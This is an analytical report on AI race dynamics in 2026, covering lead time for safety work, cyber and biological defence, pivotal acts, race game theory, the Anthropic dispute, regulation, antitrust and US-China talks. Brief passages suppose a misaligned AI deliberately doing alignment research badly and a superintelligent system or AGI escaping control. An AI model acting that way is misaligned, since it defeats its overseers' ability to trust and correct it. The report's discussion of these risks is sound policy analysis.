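In his November essay, Amodei argues that the risk from AI depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, and is not a fixed chance of disaster like a roll of the dice. He also argues that carefully built AI will be among the best defences against careless or malicious AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

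The case also requires the leader to be careful enough, and the most careful developer may not be. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that Anthropic led five of the six areas in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index but scored only 2.66 overall, a C+.

### How much safety a lead can buy

A four-month lead is too short for six months of safety work. If the leader stops to do the work, its rival catches up two months before the work is finished. The leader must then either release its system with the safety work incomplete or let the rival release first.

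More generally, suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and has *W* months of safety work to do that its rival will skip. With help from AI it can do this work *a* times as fast, and it then needs *P* months to protect everyone else. The time it has to spare is

*L* − *W*/*a* − *P*.

If the result is negative, the lead is too short. The table uses invented numbers.

| Lead | Safety work | Speed-up from AI | Time to protect others | Time to spare |
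|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 months | None | 0 months | −2 months |
| 4 months | 6 months | 2 times | 0 months | 1 month |
| 4 months | 6 months | 2 times | 3 months | −2 months |
| 9 months | 6 months | None | 3 months | 0 months |
| 9 months | 5 years | 4 times | 3 months | −9 months |
| 9 months | 5 years | 10 times | 3 months | 0 months |

Researchers disagree about how much time the safety work needs. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts possible plans by how much political support they require. Strong international cooperation might provide ten years for safety work, and action by the US government one to three years. A leading company acting alone would have only its lead of two to nine months. Greenblatt expects the company to use this time to hand the safety work over to AI systems quickly, in a way that might be "janky". The *Distillation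 of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* starts from a similar scenario, in which a responsible company leads and is willing to slow down for several months despite the drawbacks.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks a few months would be far too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping the researchers, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

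A large speed-up from AI may be hard to get. The leader would have to trust its AI with alignment research before it had finished aligning that AI, and a misaligned system might do the work badly on purpose. Some steps, such as training a model or watching how it behaves in use, also take time however capable the AI is. If AI did four fifths of a five-year programme instantly, the remaining fifth would still take a year.

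The lead can also shrink while the leader is working. A rival whose own AI doubles its speed covers a four-month gap in two months, and one that steals the leader's model closes the gap at once. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mention in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

A developer can use each month of its lead only once, but each new generation of AI may need more safety work. If every generation takes a month of safety work that a rival skips, a four-month lead is gone after four generations. Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 would use up about a third of such a lead. So a careful developer has to save its lead for when safety work is most valuable, and it may not recognise that moment.

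### Whether defence can keep up with attack

A leading developer can help defend people against a rival's AI, but this doesn't prevent the rival from building it. Helping hospitals fix their software makes them harder to attack, but the rival's system still exists and may attack something else, so the defence has to keep working. If it stops 99% of serious attacks, there is still a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent attacks gets through. A society can recover from most successful computer attacks, but it might not recover from an engineered pandemic.

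Many researchers think AI currently favours attackers in computer security. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to deal with all of them. Fixing a flaw can also be slow, and hospitals, for example, often take a long time to update their systems. Attackers can also let an unreliable AI keep trying, whereas a defender whose AI makes a mistake may shut down its own service.

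Experiments suggest that this advantage is not inevitable. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), researchers had AI agents compete to break into and protect computer systems. When a defence counted only if the service kept running, the defenders' success rate did not differ significantly from the attackers' rate of getting in. But real attackers can take weeks, while the contests lasted 15 minutes, which was too short for most multi-stage attacks and probably helped the defenders.

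*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (April 2026) shows why giving attackers and defenders the same AI is not enough. In its model, software flaws wait in a queue until defenders deal with them, while attackers try to exploit them. If AI makes both sides four times as fast, the typical queue length stays the same. If it speeds up only the attackers, the queue grows substantially and attacks increase more than proportionally.

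A simple example gives the same result. Suppose attackers find ten flaws a month in a company's software and each stays open for half a month, so about five are open at any time. If AI makes both sides four times as fast, attackers find 40 flaws a month, each stays open for an eighth of a month, and about five are still open at any time. If only the attackers speed up, about 20 are open. But even when both sides speed up, the company may suffer more break-ins. If attackers exploit one flaw in ten before the company fixes it, break-ins rise from one a month to four.

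To make people safer than before, defenders therefore need better AI than attackers have, and a careful leader could provide it while its lead lasts. AISI estimated in mid-2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cybersecurity, which gives defenders a real but short opportunity. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said much the same in April 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) summarises the centre's position as being that defenders must adopt AI at least as quickly as attackers do, and that AI could then improve security overall.

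Many organisations will not be able to afford or use AI defences, even though they face attackers with better tools. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) concerns those with old software and small security budgets. Whole countries could also be left without AI defences. *Sovereign by necessity?* points out that a country whose defence relies on another country's best models can lose access to them. A leader could protect its own customers and allies and leave everyone else exposed.

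Hugging Face's response to the July attack was a success for defence, but it doesn't clearly support the argument that a careful developer has to lead, because the company used an open-weight model that was behind the frontier. Hugging Face also has plenty of AI expertise, unlike a rural hospital or a small water company.

Defence looks less promising in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage there and that AI may increase it. A few months' lead would help only if people could develop, test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine in that time. The report also warns that research meant for defence can help attackers, just as a tool for finding software flaws helps anyone who wants to exploit them.

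### When no defence works

There may be no adequate defence against some technologies. In 2019 Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial inventions, and grey ones, which have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that some would cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom's example is that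 if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb out of glass, metal and a battery, cities would probably not have survived for long.

Nick Bostrom calls a technology a "black ball" if it would by default destroy the civilization that invents it. If AI that can design a pandemic is a black ball, a careful leading developer only postpones the danger. Its own model refuses to help, but a developer four months behind will soon have a model that might not. Someone would have to stop people from building or using such systems. Bostrom considered much stronger policing and global governance as ways to do that, and acknowledged that they could also make tyranny easier. He presented black balls as a possibility, and nobody has shown that AI is one.

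### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky has argued that the first developers of AGI may themselves have to stop others from building a dangerous AI. He expects them to have perhaps three months to two years before too many others can build an AI that would destroy the world. He reasons that if people could stop this without AGI, they could do it now, and he knows of no action that would work. The first developers would therefore have to use their aligned AI for what he calls a "pivotal act", a single action that changes the situation so much that nobody else goes on to build a dangerous one. A frequently mentioned example is destroying the chips that AI runs on.

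The definition is deliberately narrow because, as *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* explains, people are otherwise tempted to stretch the term to anything useful. An AI that could tell which mathematical statements are provable would advance mathematics, but it wouldn't be pivotal because it would be one of many contributions to progress. Helping hospitals fix their software wouldn't count either, since rival developers could continue as before.

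Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, accepts that AGI could cause human extinction and that someone would probably build an unsafe AGI if the first developers of a safe one let everyone else continue. But in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he argues that this doesn't mean the first developers should shut down the others by force. He says a company will have surprising abilities long before it has AGI, and can demonstrate them to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology.

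Critch also thinks that merely planning a pivotal act makes the race more dangerous. If a company intends to shut down its competitors, losing to it becomes much worse for them, so they take more risks to win. Employees who change jobs will reveal the plan, and rivals may come to fear for their physical safety. The company would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and they would be under pressure to act before anyone could stop them. Such a plan raises enmity, in the terms of the 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues.

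Critch thinks humanity should have ways to disable computer hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI escaping onto the internet, but that AI companies should not be the ones planning to use them. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he recommends changing course through many actions by many institutions. According to one commenter's summary, Yudkowsky replied that Critch's own example, a kind of immune system against dangerous AI, also included steps far outside what is politically acceptable.

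The events of 2026 give Critch some support. After seeing what new models could do, the US government proposed evaluators inside AI companies and, as Amodei notes, set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. No company had to use force to bring this about. But none of these measures prevents a determined developer from building a dangerous system, and Yudkowsky thinks somebody must eventually prevent that.

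### Staying ahead of authoritarian states

The geopolitical argument depends on what a lead would achieve. The educator Stefan Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (2026), he asks which capabilities the United States should lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh these, it isn't obvious that the United States would still control it.

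Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, turn the argument for racing against itself. People who want the United States to race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual work, usually assume that it would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. They also assume that states understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and argue that they make a race extremely dangerous:

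- A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have good reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project finished. It might hold back if it thought it could win, but then the race would be close and the United States might lose.
- An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if it escaped control. It would probably provide this advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when control would be hardest.
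- If the state kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would have unprecedented power at home, which might end the democracy that the project was supposed to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint if the other also holds back. The two-developer game from the start of the report becomes a trust dilemma if going fast against a careful rival brings 30 points instead of 70. The payoff would be lower because the winner is likely to lose control or provoke an attack. Each developer then does best to be careful if the other is careful (50 points rather than 30), but still does best to go fast if the other goes fast (10 rather than −10).

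The critique applies most strongly to plans for overwhelming superiority. Katzke and Futerman cite a 2024 essay in which Amodei hoped that democracies could use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of American dominance after the Cold War. The critique applies less to a country that wants to stay a few months ahead to defend itself. If AI's military benefits arrive gradually, a small lead gives the country's rivals little reason to start a war, but it also protects the country less.

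### Why a race to lead can backfire

A careful developer that joins a race also speeds it up. In the earlier example, its presence lowered the average risk from 30% to 20%. If the extra competition adds ten percentage points to each developer's risk, the average returns to 30%, cancelling the benefit.

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* explains why developers might race even if they expect to lose by it. Two players decide whether to deploy AGI first. It costs *I* to deploy and is worth *V* to the winner. With probability π it is aligned. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player *D*, whoever caused it. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

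leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − π)*D*.

The shared harm from a catastrophe cancels out, so leading is better than following whenever *V* is above *I*/π. But deploying is better than having no AGI at all only if *V* is above (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

With π = 0.8, *I* = 8 and *D* = 100, the suicide region covers AGI values from 10 to 35. If AGI is worth 20, the leader expects to lose 12 points and the follower 20. Each player would therefore rather lead, even though neither would lose anything if nobody deployed. If the catastrophe did twice as much damage (*D* = 200), the region would extend from 10 to 60.

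The "saviour's trap" affects players who believe they are more careful than their rivals. Suppose a player thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's only 60%. Leading is then worth an extra *D* times the difference between these chances, or 20 points, so the player has a stronger reason to hurry the more it fears catastrophe. With the numbers above, it would deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing to it, because it would expect to lose 28 points instead of 40.

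If the player is right about the 80% and 60%, and its rival would deploy, going first makes everyone safer. Going first becomes a trap when both players believe they are the safer one, or when hurrying destroys the advantage. In Tan's model, the chance of alignment after τ months of safety research is 1 − e^(−λτ). If λ is 0.1, a developer needs about 16 months to reach 80%. If fear of its rival makes it deploy after nine months, its chance of alignment falls to 59%, slightly worse than the rival's 60%.

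The model is bleak partly because of its assumptions that a player that waits gets nothing and that its rival's deployment ends the game. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. Yet OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack. The pause was short, but it suggests that developers don't yet behave as though second place were worthless.

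Some people who have worked at the leading companies think competition already takes priority over safety. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, announced in September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. He said both companies were more focused on beating each other and their foreign competitors than on safety (Fortune, 2026).

### The dispute over Anthropic

Anthropic is the most prominent company to present itself as a careful leader. On November 18, 2026, a broad group of critics rejected that claim in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". The statement accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

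The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised the statement and published it the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. By November 24 it had more than 1,000 signatures, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Some signatories wanted to stop AI development and others to accelerate it. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the centre, said they were all worried by a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

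The centre made more specific charges in its own announcement, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. It said that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as one of its main advantages while warning the public about it, that in February the company dropped its promises to pause alone, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The statement's charge about pausing is accurate, but its claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" is less fair, since the company's chief science officer explained the change to TIME. The statement singles out Anthropic because no other company relies so much on a reputation for safety, and doesn't claim that Anthropic is more dangerous than its rivals. One can consistently think that Anthropic is the most careful frontier developer but still not careful enough to justify racing.

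Amodei replied to such criticism on November 30 by defending the race to the top, which he believes has made the total risk lower than it would be without Anthropic. He acknowledged many mistakes and proposed a legal speed limit to prevent fully self-improving AI. This limit would restrict the activity that the signatories condemn.

The reply doesn't settle whether Anthropic has reduced the risk overall, because nobody can observe how the AI industry would have developed without Anthropic. Other companies might have moved more slowly without such a strong competitor, or taken less care without its example. Anthropic's willingness to accept a speed limit is better evidence of its intentions than its record of leading, but the proposal would bind the company only if a government adopted it.

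Lifland and his colleagues disagree with Amodei mainly about when to use the lead. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing. They still think a lead is worth having, but as a reserve in case negotiation fails.

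## Which rules within a country would change the incentives?

A government can make carelessness less profitable for every developer in its country, which no developer can do to its rivals. Its rules can lower the alignment tax, require every developer to accept it, charge developers for the harm they cause, or reduce what the winner of the race gains. By December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union had limited how fast developers may improve their models. American companies could agree on a limit among themselves, but doing so might break competition law.

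### How rules could change a developer's choice

In the invented race between developers A and B, a developer that went fast gained 40 points from the prize and lost 20 from the added danger to itself, so going fast was 20 points better than being careful. A rule changes the outcome if it shifts this difference by more than 20 points in favor of being careful.

| Rule | What it changes | When being careful becomes the better choice | Main weakness |
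|---|---|---|---|
| Funding and publishing alignment methods | A careful developer loses fewer races | It wins more than 30% of races against a fast rival, instead of 10% | Helps only developers that use the methods |
| Compulsory tests, audits or speed limits | Skipping safety brings a penalty | The expected penalty is above 20 points | Someone has to detect violations |
| Liability | A developer pays for harm to others | Expected damages are above 20 points | No company can pay for a catastrophe |
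| Sharing the winner's gains | Winning is worth less | The winner gives the loser more than a quarter of the prize | The winner may refuse to pay |
| Merging the projects | There is no rival | Immediately | One organisation holds all the power |

### Lowering the tax

Public funding can make safety cheaper for AI developers. A company that invents an alignment method and publishes it bears the whole cost, while its rivals share the benefit, so companies will probably do less of this research than would be best for the industry. Much of the cost of a safeguard also comes from building it the first time. If a government paid for one good weapons filter and published it, small developers wouldn't each need a team like the one that built Anthropic's.

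This approach does nothing about a developer that doesn't want the safeguard. Developers may also respond to safer methods by going faster, which in Gan's model cancels about a quarter to a third of the benefit. Some alignment methods, such as training on human feedback, make models more useful as well as safer, so publishing them can speed up the race.

### Making every developer pay

If the law requires every developer to pass the same tests, the alignment tax becomes more like a real tax, because a careful developer no longer falls behind by doing the work needed to pass. The penalty for skipping the tests has to be larger if some violations go unnoticed. In the example, a penalty of 25 points is enough if the regulator catches every violation. If it catches only half, the penalty has to be above 40.

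A testing law also needs tests that work and people qualified to run them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposed framework for presenting a sequence of duties as a simple list, without stating their prerequisites. For instance, a government can't usefully compare companies' safety reports until somebody has decided what the reports should measure. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, testimony to New York's city council for the US Chamber of Commerce, Tomkowitz (2026) similarly argued that companies cannot estimate the cost of complying with standards that don't exist yet.

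The timing of tests matters too, since a test before public release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. In Gan's model, audits and extra safety work do not slow the race unless a separate rule limits speed.

### Making developers pay for harm

Liability lets people who suffer harm sue the company responsible. It should work fairly well for common accidents that do limited damage, because the company expects to pay for them and can afford to.

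Liability works much less well for catastrophes. Suppose going fast carries a 5% chance of a disaster that does 10,000 points of damage to the rest of the world, or 500 on average. If the developer had to pay in full, it would choose to be careful. But a company worth 200 points can lose no more than that, so liability adds only 10 points to the average cost of going fast, less than the 20 needed. After a large enough disaster, there may also be no court left to order payment.

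Compulsory insurance would make developers pay for some of their risk in advance. If each developer had to buy 500 points of cover, a fast one would pay a premium of about 25 points, enough to change its choice. The insurer would have to charge careful developers much less, so it would need a reliable way to recognise them. American law already requires nuclear operators to buy insurance and, after a serious accident, to contribute to a shared fund, although it also caps what they owe.

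Amodei wants companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, and argues that complying with AI regulation should not protect them from lawsuits. He also thinks liability alone is not enough. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

Under a standard of reasonable care, a developer can argue that it was reasonable to skip a safeguard because its rivals skip it too, but American courts don't have to accept this defence. In the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm that their crews could have avoided with working radios. Few tugs carried radios for weather reports at the time, but the court still held the owner liable, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

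### Reducing the prize

If the winner shares its gains, rivals have less reason to hurry. Suppose the winner gives the loser 30 of its 100 points. Winning is then worth 70 and losing 30, a difference of 40. Going fast raises a developer's chance of winning by 40 percentage points, so the developer gains 16 points (40% of 40), less than the 20 it loses through added danger.

Sharing the prize has less effect if the money goes to the public instead of the rival. The winner would then have to give away more than half the prize before both developers chose to be careful. Under a windfall clause, for example, a company promises in advance to give the public part of any extremely large profits. A promise to pay either the rival or the public is hard to enforce against a company that has just become immensely powerful. Some of what a winner gains, such as control over how others use the technology,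 is also hard to share.

Merging the leading projects would end the race between them. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Wioletta Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain. She and her colleagues also think a public AI project that puts safety first could help by encouraging private companies to be more careful.

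Both ideas have drawbacks. A single merged project would have no competitor to expose its mistakes, and the people in charge of it would have extraordinary power. A public project would add another competitor to the race, so it would have to keep putting safety first even when private rivals pulled ahead.

### The White House accord

In September 2026 the American government chose voluntary promises. President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. The company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control:

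1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from both the internal and the external auditors.

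The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord mentions that governments might eventually turn these measures into law. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no legal duties or penalties and doesn't limit speed.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told journalists that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that several of the practices were already in place. It also notes that such controls don't always work and gives the Hugging Face attack as an example.

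An accord without penalties barely changes the payoffs in the two-developer race. It could still matter indirectly, because a board committee that has received a written warning will find it harder to claim later that nobody knew, and a court might use the four layers as a measure of reasonable care. The government has also become more demanding since September, and has given frontier developers until the end of the year to hire external auditors.

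### Amodei's five principles

In June 2026, Amodei wrote that the policies Anthropic had supported, such as transparency laws and limits on chip exports, were "not enough". He proposed that qualified outsiders test the most capable models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he compared such testing to aircraft inspection and wanted a government agency with the power to block or withdraw dangerous models.

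His November essay went further and listed five principles for a law on frontier AI:

- risk assessments;
- testing and auditing;
- embedded evaluators;
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors;
- pacing the frontier.

The first three would mainly produce information and make every company take similar precautions. The last two would directly affect how fast companies develop AI, which the White House accord does not do.

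The speed limit would make a company wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. In the earlier example of a company that finishes a new frontier model every ten weeks, a 60-day wait would keep the newest model from its capability researchers about 86% of the time, compared with 20% for a 14-day wait. With a 90-day wait, they could never use the newest model, because the company would finish its successor before the wait ended.

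Because every company would wait equally long, none would lose its place by complying. But a company could cheat without anyone outside noticing, since the rule concerns what its own researchers do with an unreleased model. Enforcing the speed limit would therefore require the embedded evaluators. Lawmakers would also have to decide which models count as frontier models and which research makes later models more capable. Finding faulty training data, for example, can make a model both safer and more capable.

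Amodei wants a federal law that sets a minimum standard and leaves states mostly free to go further. Tomkowitz takes the opposite view, testifying that overlapping state and city rules confuse businesses, especially small ones. A single national rule is simpler to follow, but if Congress made it weak and blocked stricter state laws, developers could have less reason to be careful than before.

### California and the European Union

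California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a law about transparency. Most of its duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

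SB 53 makes a company's safety promises enforceable but lets the company decide what to promise. The company can change its safety framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and it did not prevent the change.

The penalties are also small, at most $1 million per violation. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that much revenue about every 11 minutes. New York has since enacted its own law on frontier models, the RAISE Act.

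The EU's AI Act requires more of developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They have to test the models, reduce risks that could affect society as a whole, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue. For a company earning $11.5 billion a quarter, the maximum fine would be about $1.4 billion, enough to affect whether it skips a test.

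A 2026 EU amendment to the Act postponed duties for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). These duties cover uses such as hiring and medical devices, so the delay has little direct effect on the race between frontier developers. The frontier developers' own duties are in a different part of the Act and began in August 2025. The original timetable allowed the European Commission to fine them from August 2026.

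The Act may miss some dangers because of its wording. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the Act defines serious incidents in terms of AI systems, while frontier developers' duties concern models. Reading the definition literally could defeat the purpose of the reporting duty, so the institute argues for a broader reading. The difference could matter if a research model that never became part of a product carried out an attack.

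Neither law limits how quickly a company may make its models more capable. The laws seem to have some effect, though, since companies published fuller safety frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

If no law sets a speed limit, the leading developers could try to agree on one. In the United States, they would face the Sherman Act of 1890. The problem arises in four steps:

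1. Section 1 of the Act forbids agreements between separate companies that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may delay its own model for as long as it likes, but the same delay can be illegal if it is part of a deal with a rival.
2. AI companies compete partly on how fast their products improve. If they agree to improve more slowly, customers get less for their money, much as they would if the companies had agreed to limit supply.
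3. Courts condemn the plainest deals of this kind, called naked restraints, without examining their effects. They judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.
4. Safety may not count as one of those benefits. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap work would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected this defence because the law assumes that competition serves the public, and only Congress can decide otherwise.

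A company that loses such a case may have to pay three times the damage it caused, and serious violations can be crimes. ProMarket warned that even a well-intentioned alliance in which AI companies exchange sensitive information to protect important software could violate Section 1.

Official encouragement doesn't necessarily protect the companies either. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that government officials had known about it and tacitly approved. The AI companies could therefore face legal risk if they used the regular meetings in the White House accord to agree on a pace of development.

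These restrictions do not apply to a speed limit that Congress imposes, because companies that obey a law aren't making an agreement with each other. Companies may also join together to ask Congress for such a law.

### The lawsuit and the waiver

Amodei foresaw the problem in his September essay. He wrote that the government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between companies but would not need to take part in them. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but did not think safety work had to wait for an exemption or a law.

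They may have had different activities in mind. A company can hire evaluators or delay its own model without anyone's permission. It needs legal protection mainly when it agrees with a competitor to hold back, and Gan's model suggests that this achieves much more than holding back alone.

Six days after the essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their argument that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement, largely on September 12, when three of them publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals. The subscribers say a slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They don't object to AI regulation or to companies asking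 for an exemption. Their lead lawyer argues that it would be dangerous to leave AI safety to private agreements between companies that profit from AI.

The subscribers have to prove there was an agreement, and a few approving posts on social media are fairly weak evidence of one. No one said in the posts how much slower development should be or what would happen to a company that didn't comply. But even an unsuccessful lawsuit could make companies' lawyers more cautious about what executives discuss with their rivals.

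Before Amodei's essay, senators had tried to include a narrow antitrust exemption for AI in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Companies have asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The Trump administration has been hostile to the idea. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time, as Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), published in the *Washington Monthly*, called the request "a ruse".

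Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from regulators. The Chamber, a business group, quotes seven unnamed experts, so the answers are informed opinions and not a representative survey. Several thought the rule of reason could already distinguish real safety work from a cartel. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Another cited the 1978 engineers' case and doubted that regulators should balance safety against competition at all. A third said the major developers had shown that they lacked the incentives to prevent the risks, so the government should regulate AI directly.

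Regulators could give this guidance without a new law. A company can describe a planned agreement to the Department of Justice and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the agreement. The department and the Federal Trade Commission are also updating their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests.

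Guidance would probably be enough for shared tests and incident reports. It offers less protection for an agreement on speed, because a review letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers. An exemption would protect the companies better, but it would also let them set the limit, and they could choose one that slows research just enough to save them money while keeping newcomers out. A limit set by Congress or a regulator avoids both problems, provided the companies don't write it.

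### Objections to regulation

One objection is that rules protect the companies already in the lead. A $20 million audit costs 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, but 20% for one that earns $100 million. Karpf made a similar complaint about Amodei's proposals.

Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small companies, as SB 53 does for most of its duties. However, a small company that builds a dangerous model would then be exempt too. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover that company, but regulators would have to test the model before they knew whether the law applied. Public funding for audits and safeguards would help newcomers without exempting them.

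Regulation can also delay products that people need. Amodei's September essay gives a personal example of the harm such delays can do. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. But he argues that pacing doesn't mean halting progress, and that people could keep using existing models in the meantime.

About 60 million people die each year. If more advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, delaying it by two months would lead to about five million more deaths. A catastrophe that killed everyone would mean about eight billion deaths, so the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of that catastrophe by more than about 0.06 percentage points. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible, or that developers would learn nothing in two months, would still reject the delay. This rough calculation also ignores lives that AI could save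 by preventing other catastrophes.

Finally, strict rules could send AI development abroad, depending on what triggers them. The EU's duties apply to any developer that sells a model in the EU, so a company can't avoid them by moving its researchers to another country. A limit on how companies use AI in their own research is easier to escape, because it depends on where the research takes place. Moving would still be slow and expensive for a frontier developer, which needs enormous data centres and many advanced chips. A foreign rival that was never under the rule wouldn't have to move, and could use the delay to catch up.

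## How could rival countries and open-weight developers be included?

A government can punish AI developers that work or sell on its territory, but it has little power over a foreign company that does neither, and it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. States have three main ways to deal with a rival's developers: agree on common limits, deny the rival access to chips, or threaten to sabotage its most dangerous projects. By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and tell each other about incidents, but neither had accepted a limit on developing it.

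### What the United States and China have agreed

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, 2026. Afterwards, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Their statements, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Economic officials had also discussed giving each other early warning of threats (*US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, Hürriyet Daily News). The Associated Press reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, ABC News, 2026), and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted that it ended without a formal AI agreement (*Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

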